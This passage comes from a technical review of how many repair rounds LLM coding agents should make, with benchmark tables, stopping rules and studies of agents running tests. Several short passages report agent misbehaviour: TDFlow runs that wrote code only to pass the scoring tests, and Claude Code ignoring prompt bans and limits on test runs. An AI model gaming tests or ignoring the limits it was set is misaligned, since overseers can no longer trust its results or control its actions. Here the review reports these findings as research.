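| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | Writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

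The table shows relative increases, not percentage points. A loop that goes from solving 10 percent of tasks to solving 20 percent gains 10 points, which would appear in the table as 100. A rise from 80 to 88 percent gains 8 points but would appear as 10.

Compounding each row gives a rough estimate of how quickly the gains accumulate. Three repairs deliver over 90 percent of the ten-repair gain in four of the six configurations, 77 percent for the chat loop and 67 percent for INTERVENOR. A fourth repair brings those two to 88 and 81 percent. INTERVENOR's later repairs each solve at most about one more HumanEval problem.

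The 871.4 percent gain shows how misleading the result of a first repair can be. OpenCodeInterpreter normally puts the MBPP tests in its first prompt, but in this version the model learned about them only from the failure report. MBPP descriptions often leave out the function name that the tests rely on. If a task said only "return the second-largest distinct value" and the model named its function `runner_up`, a test that calls `second_largest` would fail even if the code was otherwise correct. So the repair step supplied missing requirements more than it corrected mistakes. The same step added only 4.6 percent when the tests were in the first prompt.

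Kiecker and colleagues also found that the curves for a given tool had much the same shape with all three models, even when their starting points were far apart. They conclude that the workflow and its feedback influence repair more than the model does. That is plausible for these models, but the researchers didn't repeat every run or compare repairs with fresh attempts, and larger models may need fewer repairs.

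### Four repairs with seven models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports absolute scores, which are easier to interpret. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 wrote a program for each problem at temperature zero and then made up to four repairs, each time given the previous program and its error message. The table shows the cumulative percentage of problems solved after each attempt.

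| Model | HumanEval, first program | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first program | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
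| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

The total gains are 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, and the first two repairs account for 76 to 95 percent of them. Some of the gain has little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its reasoning text sometimes kept the software from extracting its first program. On MBPP, the first prompt contained only the function's signature and description, so an error message could again supply an example that the prompt lacked.

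The chance of a successful repair depends on the type of error. On HumanEval, models repaired about 77 percent of name errors, in which a program uses something it never defined, and about 66 percent of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45 percent of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns the wrong value. A name error identifies exactly what is missing, whereas an assertion error only shows that the logic is wrong somewhere, as with the first `second_largest`.

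A problem counts as solved once any attempt passes, and the loop then stops. The cumulative score therefore can't fall, even if a repair turns a nearly correct program into a hopeless one. Arimbur describes repair as a "universal" improvement, but this scoring makes any other finding almost impossible.

The same tests supply the error messages and decide the score. The loop therefore never tries to repair a program that the scoring tests accept, and any faulty program that passes them counts as a success. When a user's tests are incomplete or wrong, the loop may change a correct program or accept a faulty one.

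With a less reliable checker, more rounds of repair can make answers much worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) used a model to judge answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Running a fixed five rounds of repair reduced the share of valid answers from 72.7 to 9.7 percent. On a harder set, MATH-500, the share fell from 79.8 to 15.0 percent.

Improving the repair prompt can help more than adding rounds. When Arimbur asked models to identify the cause of the error before rewriting the program, Llama 3.3 70B reached 96.3 percent on HumanEval after two repairs, compared with 93.3 percent after four with the plain prompt. Qwen3 reached 97.0 percent, compared with 92.7 percent. Part of the difference is noise, since Llama 3.3's score after two repairs with the plain prompt varied from 87.8 to 90.9 percent between runs.

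### The token comparison with resampling

Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts at temperature 0.8 and concluded that repair always uses fewer tokens. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas resampling produced all five programs even when the first was correct.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Llama 3.3 70B used 231,000 tokens for five samples of each problem, or about 46,000 for one sample of each. If fresh attempts also stopped at the first pass, only the problems that failed at first, about 17 percent, would need more samples. Even if all of those used the full five, the total would be

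$$46{,}000 \times (1 + 4 \times 0.17) \approx 78{,}000$$

The last column of the table applies this calculation to all four models.

| Model | Repair: solved | Repair: tokens | Five samples: solved | Five samples: tokens | Tokens if sampling stopped at a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 | about 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 | about 78,000 |
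| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 | about 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 | about 66,000 |

The estimates assume that a first sample at temperature 0.8 succeeds as often as the first program at temperature zero, and that hard problems need no more tokens than easy ones. If hard problems need longer programs, the gap in tokens narrows. Even so, the data don't show that repair saves tokens, and they suggest that fresh attempts would have used fewer. Repair solves four more problems than fresh attempts with Llama 3.3, six more with Scout, the same number with Qwen3, and five fewer with the 8B model.

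### Harder problems and reasoning models

Few difficult problems remain for later attempts to solve on HumanEval and MBPP. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, chose 32 LeetCode problems that four models had most often failed, and allowed ten attempts at each in Python and Java. Each new prompt included all earlier programs and their results.

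DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, kept improving over many rounds, while the non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped after one or two. In a calibration run, DeepSeek-R1 solved 22 of the 32 problems within ten attempts. About a quarter of those successes came after the fourth attempt, so a limit of three repairs would have prevented them.

In the study, an error counts as fixed if the next program passes more tests, even if it still fails some. By that measure, the reasoning models fixed 52 to 60 percent of wrong answers and the other models fixed 24 to 31 percent. All the models had more trouble with programs that ran too slowly, fixing about 20 percent of them. Fixing such a program often requires a different algorithm, and the feedback was only a general instruction to make the program faster.

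These results show that some models can benefit from a longer loop, but they don't show that feedback is the reason. Zhang and Kothari didn't run ten fresh attempts for comparison. They also selected problems that the models had failed at temperature 0.1, then raised the temperature to 0.9 for the three models that allowed it. Some successes would probably have come from trying again with more variety, even without feedback.

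### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to calculate a suitable limit for each model. They gave 18 models six attempts at each HumanEval problem and fitted an exponential curve to the results:

$$E(t) = E_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

$E_0$ is the success rate of the first program, $t$ counts the repairs, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly effectiveness falls. $E(t)$ appears to be the share of the still-unsolved problems that repair $t$ solves. If so, the curve for Codestral 22B predicts that the model will solve 90 percent of the problems within six attempts, close to the reported 89 percent.

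The number of repairs before effectiveness has fallen by $\theta$ percent is

$$t_\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(\frac{100}{100-\theta}\right)$$

For Codestral, $\lambda$ is 0.339, so effectiveness halves after 2.05 repairs, which the method rounds up to a limit of 3. Effectiveness falls by 80 percent after 4.75 repairs, which gives a limit of 5. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ is 1.114, and the corresponding limits are 1 and 2.

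Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60 to 80 percent of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. But the success rate on the remaining tasks can fall that much without any loss of ability. Suppose that every attempt is independent and starts fresh, with a 90 percent chance of success on each task in one half of the set and a 10 percent chance on each task in the other half. The first attempt solves 50 percent of the tasks, the second solves 18 percent of those left, and the third solves 11 percent. The success rate falls by 78 percent only because most of the easy tasks have already been solved.

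A more useful test compares restarting with making another repair at the same point. Adnan and Kuhn kept the limit of six attempts for nine models but cleared the conversation at the calculated point, leaving only the original task. On average, continuous repair solved 81.2 percent of the problems, compared with 85.2 percent when restarting at the 50 percent threshold and 84.7 percent at the 80 percent threshold. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6 to 82.3 percent. At the 50 percent threshold, Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem than with continuous repair, but at the 80 percent threshold all nine models did at least slightly better.

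This is good evidence for including a restart in a short loop on small tasks, and it fits Verma's finding that fresh attempts beat repair in small models. The evidence for the formula is weaker, because the restart points came from the same problems used to test them. The experiment also didn't compare them with a restart at an arbitrary point or a run of six fresh attempts. The two thresholds gave similar averages, so restarting at all may matter more than restarting at the calculated moment.

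### A cost example

A designer who knows roughly what a solved task is worth can decide round by round. If the next repair succeeds with probability $q$, costs $c$, and a solved task is worth $V$, the repair is worth making when

$$qV > c$$

In Arimbur's HumanEval results, Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 problems on its first attempt, leaving 28. If a repair call costs 10 cents and a solved problem is worth 1 dollar, a round of repair pays for itself when it solves more than 10 percent of the remaining problems.

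| Repair | Problems left | Solved | Success rate | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | $2.80 | $11.00 |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 12% | $1.70 | $2.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 20% | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 8% | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The rule gives three repairs. If a solved problem were worth only 70 cents, the second round would lose 30 cents, so under the rule repairs would stop after the first. That would be a mistake, because the third round would gain 60 cents, more than the second would lose. A rule based only on the next round can lead to this mistake.

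The third round's apparent advantage over the second, though, is only one problem, which is too small a difference to base a plan on. Across all seven models combined, the success rates for the four rounds are 34, 14, 12 and 4 percent. At 1 dollar per solved problem, three repairs is still the right limit, and the fourth round needs about 28 calls for each problem it solves.

The calculation treats every pass as a correct answer. If a repair produces a false pass with probability $w$, and a false pass causes a loss of $L$, the condition becomes $qV - wL > c$. Problems that still fail after several rounds are mostly hard, and Stroebl and colleagues' figures imply that false passes are common on hard problems. Late repairs are therefore usually worth less than a benchmark table suggests.

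### Rules for stopping

The loop pseudocode earlier used a fixed budget, which is only one way to end a loop.

| Rule | The loop stops or changes course when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | It has made a set number of repairs | Treats promising and hopeless programs alike |
| No progress | The best score hasn't improved for several rounds | Can miss progress that the tests don't show |
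| Repeated error | The same failure keeps returning | Different faults can look the same |
| Cost limit | The money, tokens or time run out | Ignores whether the next attempt is likely to work |
| Fresh attempt | Any of these limits is reached | May throw away useful work |

A fixed number of retries is easy to compare across studies and guarantees that the loop ends, but the loop can waste all its retries on every failure. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a sequence of 113 reports in which the loop used all 16 retries each time without producing a runnable test.

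Stopping a loop when it no longer makes progress can avoid many of these attempts. In Zhang and Kothari's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs for one problem, and all were too slow. Nine of them passed 99.56 percent of the tests and one passed 99.85 percent. A loop that stopped after three revisions without improvement would have avoided six attempts. The high scores were misleading because passing the remaining tests required a faster algorithm.

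A rule that stops after three errors of the same type can stop too early. In Arimbur's study, Llama 3.1 8B produced three programs with assertion errors for one problem and then solved it on the fourth attempt. OpenHands uses a narrower rule that stops an agent when the same action leads to an error at least three times. It also checks for longer cycles, such as two alternating actions.

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) uses several rules to limit an agent that repairs programs for specialised AI chips. The agent has at most five repair rounds and can use only three of them on build errors. Each task has a limit of 480 agent turns, which can rise to 600 only after measurable progress, such as a new best version or a full test run that passes 90 percent of cases.

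### Switching to a fresh attempt

*Blueprint2Code* makes up to five repairs and then starts again from its next-best plan. Restarting takes little work for a short function but a lot in a repository, where the agent has to explore the code again.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, measured the effect of restarting using 147,002 recorded agent runs. They simulated stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same task, with both runs counted toward one token limit. Continuing the original run solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons, and seven of the other eight were exact ties. In one setting with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7 percent of tasks and restarting solved 20.7 percent.

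Restarting would work better if a monitor could identify the runs that were going wrong. The monitors in the study could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but that is little help in deciding when to restart, because the new run is on the same task. At 20,000 tokens, they did no better than chance at separating successful from failed runs on the same task.

An agent can keep some of its work when it restarts. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a small monitor predicted would fail, then gave the same model a new conversation and optional access to the old edits. With Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, this raised the resolve rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarting without the edits raised it to 66.8 percent. The budgets weren't equal, since restarts with the edits used 43.8 percent more tokens than ordinary single runs and restarts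 without them used 18.2 percent more. Still, the result suggests that failed code doesn't always harm the next attempt if the model can inspect it and choose whether to use it.

### Stopping after success, or when repair can't help

Agents also keep working after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. Successful runs took an average of 1.3 to 3.6 versions to reach a correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. Those by Claude Haiku 5.5 then continued for a median of 10 more steps, or 54 percent of the run. For GPT-6 Luna, the figures were 6 steps and 36 percent.

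Most of this extra work was checking, which is reasonable for an agent that can't see the official tests. Such an agent can't tell when it has first reached a correct patch, so stopping there would save work only in theory. The extra work also did harm in some cases. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one. Keeping the best version would help only if the agent's own tests could identify it.

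Some failures cannot be fixed by changing the program. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives examples such as a read-only file system or an unavailable dependency. An agent should check whether it can recover before it stops, but once it has established that the obstacle is outside its control, it should report what it needs instead of attempting another repair.

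## Repair loops in agents that work on real repositories

The case for repair loops also depends on gains from short tasks carrying over to real repositories, where an agent has to decide what to run and often has no test for the bug. In the most direct experiment so far, two commercial agents fixed almost as many bugs without running the project's code as they did when running it. Agents do much better when people give them correct tests, which suggests that poor tests limit them more than poor repairs do.

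### How often agents run tests

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first examined 7,745 public traces from four agents and twelve models on two sets of issues, SWE-bench Verified and the 300-issue SWE-bench Lite. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, with averages for each agent and model pairing ranging from 2.0 for mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of the variation comes from the model, since OpenHands with GPT-5 averaged 4.1.

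About 58 percent of the test runs passed, and later ones passed more often. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate rose from 42 percent in the first third of the agent's run to 72 percent in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rate rises because agents come to understand the issue better and run more suitable tests. But agents often use early test runs to reproduce the bug, and those tests should fail until the agent fixes it.

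### Bug fixing with and without execution

The traces show how often agents test but not whether testing helps, so Lin and colleagues ran three agents on the first 100 issues of Lite and the first 100 of Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and OpenCode with the much weaker open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every issue at each of five levels of access to execution, for 3,000 runs in total.

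At the lowest level, the prompt prohibited tests and project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing, but the agent could still read and edit files. The second level allowed one test run, and the third allowed three. The fourth allowed unlimited runs, with a reminder that each had a cost, and the fifth had no restrictions. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved.

| Agent | Issues | No execution | One run | Three runs | Cost reminder | Unrestricted |
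|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Lin and colleagues highlight Claude Code's result on Lite, where it resolved 63 percent of the issues without execution and 64 percent with it. Without execution, it used 56 percent fewer tokens and 48 percent less time. On Verified, the resolution rates differed by 3 points, and Claude Code used 62 percent fewer tokens without execution. Codex's token use fell far less, by 14 percent on Lite and 1 percent on Verified. For both agents, skipping execution also removes the need to maintain a test environment for every repository.

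Despite the ban, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified runs with the tool itself blocking test commands. Claude Code then resolved 63 percent of issues, compared with 67 percent without restrictions, so forbidden test runs don't explain why the gap is small.

The one-run and three-run budgets are harder to interpret because only the prompt enforced them. When told it had one test run, Claude Code attempted more than six per issue, and OpenCode attempted 11 to 13, about as many as with no limit. OpenCode still got its best results under the one-run budget. Lin and colleagues attribute its weaker unrestricted results to test output filling its limited context, but that explanation fits poorly with the similar number of test runs. The budgets are better read as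 a test of different prompts than of different amounts of execution.

### Why execution made so little difference

One reason is that many runs involved little repair. The commercial agents made a single edit in 54 to 66 percent of their runs, whether or not they could execute code. In such a run, an agent may still have executed code before the edit to reproduce the bug, but it did not revise its patch afterward.

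The agents also rarely needed execution to find the right file. On issues that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one correct file about 97 to 98 percent of the time. Even on failed issues, both commercial agents edited a correct file 85 to 91 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same with and without execution. Only about half of Claude Code's attempts to reproduce a bug gave it useful information about the bug's location.

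The agents' own checks also missed most of the remaining errors. Among failed issues on which the agent tested its patch, the patch passed at least one test in 81 percent of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's. In the earlier false-pass formula, $f$ was high for the tests that the agents chose. This measure is loose because it counts a single passing test at any point after the first edit, even if another test failed later. The percentages are also approximate because the totals for failed issues differ between parts of the paper.

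*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives an example of how a wrong patch can pass an agent's checks. On some high-resolution screens, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The correct fix changes three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent found the right file and identified the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four display files.

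None of the 19 agents in that study solved this issue or 11 other issues with similarly small fixes. In 10 of these 12 issues, the best agent changed the wrong part of the program's design or misjudged how far the fix should extend. A test based on the same misunderstanding can pass, and rerunning it gives the agent no reason to reconsider.

OpenCode failed differently, usually without a passing test to mislead it. It tested its patch in only about half of its failed runs, and a test passed in just 11 percent of those.

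### How much the experiment can rule out

Two hundred issues are too few to exclude a small benefit from execution. The two commercial agents provide 400 pairs of runs. In 21 pairs, only the run with execution succeeded, and in 16, only the run without it did. Execution therefore raised the resolve rate by 5 in 400, or 1.25 percentage points. If the pairs are independent, the 95 percent interval is about

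$$1.25 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{100}{400}\sqrt{37-\frac{5^2}{400}} \approx 1.25 \pm 3.0$$

The data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 2 points to a gain of about 4. At this rate of disagreement between runs, an experiment would need about 1,800 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also ran a formal test of whether each gap was smaller than 5 points, and only Codex on Verified passed. They still describe the other results as equivalent in places, which is too strong. A gain of 3 or 4 points could easily be worth the extra tokens if the bugs matter.

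Lin and colleagues also took the first issues in each set's standard order rather than a random sample, which may give some repositories too much weight.

Another objection is that the models may have seen the issues and their fixes in training, in which case they would have little need to test the fixes. Lin and colleagues reply that the patches written with and without execution were identical for only 24 percent of issues with Claude Code and 1 percent with Codex. This is good evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could have learned the idea behind a fix and still write it differently each time.

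They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of Verified, and that OpenCode showed no benefit from execution either. However, Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, whose issues and fixes were already public, and OpenCode solved so few issues that a benefit would be hard to see. Their two points make memorisation a less likely explanation for the whole result, but don't rule it out.

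Newer models have since replaced both commercial models. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three agents they tested. A stronger model might need tests even less on the same bugs, or it might use them better.

The most important limit is the type of task, because a bug fix of a few lines in a well-known repository may need tests less than almost any other programming work. To check whether execution helps more with larger changes, Lin and colleagues grouped the Verified issues by the number of separate blocks of code in the official fix. The table shows Claude Code's results.

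| Blocks changed | Issues | No execution | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 72.6% | 79.0% |
| 2 or 3 | 25 | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 or more | 13 | 46.2% | 23.1% |

Execution seems to help with the smaller fixes and hurt with the largest. Lin and colleagues conclude that the data refute the idea that execution becomes more useful as complexity increases. But the last row compares six solved issues with three, and Codex solved equal numbers in that group, so the data fail to support the idea rather than refute it.

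Lin and colleagues themselves expect execution to be useful for work such as improving performance, where an agent has to measure how fast the program runs. *ReCodeAgent* (2026), which translates whole repositories into another programming language, provides some evidence from longer tasks. It reports that removing its dedicated validation agent reduced success on the tests by 30.3 percent, more than removing any other agent. The translating agent then had to do the validation too, so this measures the value of a separate tester more than the value of execution itself, but it is still a reason not to generalise from short fixes.

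### Tests that agents write themselves

An agent that can freely run code may still write no tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with different models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. With GPT-5.2, the agent created new test files for 2.4 percent of the issues and resolved 71.8 percent. With Kimi K2 Thinking, it created them for 97.6 percent and resolved 63.4 percent.

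That comparison mostly reflects differences between the models, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. They asked two models that wrote fewer tests to write at least one test file per issue, and told two models that often wrote tests to write no test files.

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
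| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | -49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | -32.9% |

The largest change was 13 issues out of 500, or 2.6 percentage points, and none of the four changes was statistically significant. Both models told to write no tests solved fewer issues. Together, they lost 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8, so the true loss could be zero or about 5 points. Chen and colleagues rightly don't claim that the agents were equally effective without new tests.

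The models also followed the new instructions only some of the time. Gemini started writing tests on 37 percent of the issues, while the other three models changed their behaviour as requested on 68 to 93 percent. All the agents could still run the repository's existing tests or short commands, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not the value of running code in general.

With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total did not change. Each condition had only one run per issue, so randomness could account for many of these changes.

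Adding tests has so little effect partly because the agents used many of them to inspect the program. In the runs that solved an issue, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 5 assertions and 20 print statements, which only display a value. To Rombaut, the small effect of the prompts suggests that how an agent's software organises testing matters more than whether the model chooses to write tests.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SWE-Doctor* when they used one of three better, specialised test generators in place of mini-SWE-agent's own bug-reproduction step. With GPT-5.4 on 100 Verified issues, the original agent solved 74 and the three modified versions solved 71, 71 and 73. These differences could be chance, but they give no sign that the specialised generators helped.

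Many of the generated tests were wrong. Depending on the generator, 30 to 58 of the 100 tests still failed after the official fix, so an agent trying to pass them would work towards the wrong behaviour. The correct tests hardly helped. On the issues where a generator's test reproduced the bug, the agent solved between one fewer and two more issues than the original version did.

A correct test can cover only part of an issue. In one case, Django's admin pages displayed Chinese text as codes such as `\u4e2d`, both in an editable form and on a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form, passed the test and submitted a patch that left the read-only page broken.

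Guo and colleagues' own agent, SWE-Doctor, uses tests differently, to gather information for the model that writes the patch. It lists the separate requirements in the issue, writes a test for each, and runs the tests in a debugger. It then records the apparent location of the fault and the values the program produced, and gives both to the model. These findings can be useful even when a test's expected value is wrong.

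Across five models, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 59.4 percent of the Python bug-fixing issues in SWE-bench Pro, 8.0 to 8.9 points more than two other agents. The other agents could also run code, so the improvement must come from how SWE-Doctor works, though its extra steps also give the model more computation. This result is the best evidence against the general claim that running code has little value. The issues were harder than those Lin and colleagues used, and SWE-Doctor treats a failed test as a source of information as well as something to make pass.

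### Agents that receive correct tests

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a repair loop can work with good tests. The system is given the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. One subagent reads the failing tests, explores the repository and proposes a patch. TDFlow runs the tests, and a second subagent investigates each failure with a debugger and writes a report. The first subagent then receives all the earlier patches and reports and writes a new patch for the original code. The loop runs for up to ten rounds.

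With GPT-5, TDFlow resolved 94.3 percent of the 455 Verified issues that it could run, which corresponds to 429 issues. Without the debugging subagents it resolved 87.2 percent, so detailed investigation of the failures appears to have helped. Another 45 issues didn't work with TDFlow's software, and counting them as failures would lower the 94.3 percent to about 86 percent.

This score isn't comparable with ordinary SWE-bench results, because the loop had access to the tests that decided the score. The model also had these tests before it wrote its first patch, and they specified what to build, including details that the issue may have left out. Some of the gain therefore came from a clearer specification and would have appeared without any repair.

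A comparison on Lite partly separates the two effects because every system used GPT-4.1 and received the same human-written tests. The table shows four of the five systems.

| System | Resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 47.8% | $1.32 |
| SWE-agent | 49.0% | $0.89 |
| Agentless | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| TDFlow | 88.8% | $1.51 |

Agentless wrote up to 40 separate patches per issue and used the tests to choose one, so it resembles a series of fresh attempts. TDFlow resolved 28 percentage points more of the issues, at nearly three times the cost. This is encouraging for repair on real issues, but the systems had unequal budgets and searched the repository differently. Han and colleagues excluded the issues that failed to run, which numbered 91 of 300 for OpenHands and 22 for TDFlow.

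Access to the scoring tests could encourage an agent to write code just to pass them. Three programmers inspected the patches and logs from 800 runs on Lite and Verified and found seven such cases. Han and colleagues counted these as failures. TDFlow prevents its patches from changing test files and repeatedly reminds the model to fix the underlying issue.

When TDFlow had to write its own tests for Verified, it resolved only 68.0 percent of issues and cost about four times as much per issue. It can't correct a bad test once the loop starts, so it may use all its rounds trying to pass one. On issues where all its tests were valid, it resolved 93.3 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that writing tests is now the main obstacle. It is probably a large one, but the issues with valid tests are also likely to be the ones the model understood best, so better tests alone might not raise the rest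 to 93 percent.

Correct tests are also hard to generate. *REAgent* (2026) counts a generated test as correct if it reproduces the bug and passes after the official fix. A test of existing behaviour counts as correct if it always passes. By that standard, only 23 to 46 percent of its tests were correct, compared with 13 percent of those from a simple prompt. The paper still reports that imperfect tests improved its results, so wrong tests don't always cause the harm found in other studies.

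### Repair without enough context

A correct test can show that code is wrong without giving the model enough information to fix it. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, studied this with 304 Java methods from 75 real projects. They removed the code that raises exceptions, the signals a program sends when it can't continue normally. They then prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to restore the behaviour, using the developers' own tests as a guide.

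The basic prompt contained only the method and the tests for its exceptions. Zhong and colleagues' system, EXCODER, added information from the project, such as which methods and variables were available, how to construct the required exception, and which lines the tests reached. Both versions could make up to four repairs, using the compiler and test errors. The table shows pass@1, and its last column adds automatically generated tests based on the original code, which the model never saw.

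| Prompt | Repairs | Developers' tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 73.36 | 63.55 |
| Basic | Up to 4 | 83.78 | 71.12 |
| Added context | None | 85.92 | 75.72 |
| Added context | Up to 4 | 96.02 | 78.95 |

On the developers' tests, four rounds of repair with the basic prompt did slightly worse than adding context without any repair. Most successful repairs came in the first round. Zhong and colleagues suggest that error messages help with surface mistakes but can't replace missing information. For example, one program called `getErrorMessage()`, which didn't exist in the project. A compiler can reject that name, but its error message doesn't show that the correct one is `getMessage()`.

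Repair also improved the version with context, adding 10.1 points on the developers' tests. With the generated tests included, it added only 3.2 points, so most of the 10.1-point gain came from programs that passed the developers' tests but behaved differently from the original code elsewhere.

Manual inspection of programs written without repair found the same problem. About a quarter of those that passed the developers' tests were not equivalent to the original. In one project, a video post could contain either an embed code or a file, and the original code rejected a file whenever an embed code was present, even an empty one. The model's version allowed the file if the embed code was empty. The only relevant test used "something" as the embed code, so both versions passed.

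### What traces of failed runs can show

Studying traces takes far fewer resources than running new experiments. The traces in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) seem at first to show that long repair loops are a bad sign, since failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark.

But failed runs may be longer because the issues are harder. If an agent takes 20 steps on easy issues and 60 on hard ones, and fails mainly on the hard ones, its failed runs will be longer on average even if the extra steps do no harm.

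Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the lengths of failed and successful runs, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the Verified issues. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But when they compared different agents on the same issue, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. The second comparison accounts for issue difficulty but not for differences between agents, and a stronger agent may both take more steps and solve more issues. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the same agent took more steps on the same issue.

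The same problem affects evidence about testing. Across the 19 agents, those that spent more of their steps on validation tended to solve more issues, with a correlation of 0.50. But one agent spent only 0.1 percent of its steps on validation and still solved about 78 percent of the issues. Agents also kept roughly the same testing habits on small and large fixes. The correlation may therefore reflect which models test often more than how much testing helps them. The small effects in the experiments by Lin's and Chen's groups support that reading.

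In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific warning signs in 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Long stretches of reading and searching without an edit or test occurred in 56 percent of failed runs and 41 percent of successful ones. These stretches were also twice as common on hard issues as on easy ones, so they too may largely reflect difficulty. Successful runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to end without a recognised final test (63 percent versus 58 percent).

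Traces are more useful for identifying how a run went wrong. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failures in which SWE-agent reached the right code but edited it badly. Repeated, confused attempts accounted for 10.5 percent of the shortest quarter of these runs and 52.9 percent of the longest quarter. In another 10 to 11 percent of both short and long runs, the agent had a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it. A limit on run length might therefore stop some of the confused attempts but would probably do little to protect nearly correct fixes.

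## Reliability over many steps and long projects

A resolve rate is an average over many separate issues, which isn't enough information for someone who gives an agent the same job every day or a project with hundreds of dependent steps. Checking every step can make a long task far more reliable, but only if the checks catch most errors and a retry has a real chance of succeeding. The best-known long projects of 2026 began with unusually good checks.

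### Three meanings of reliability

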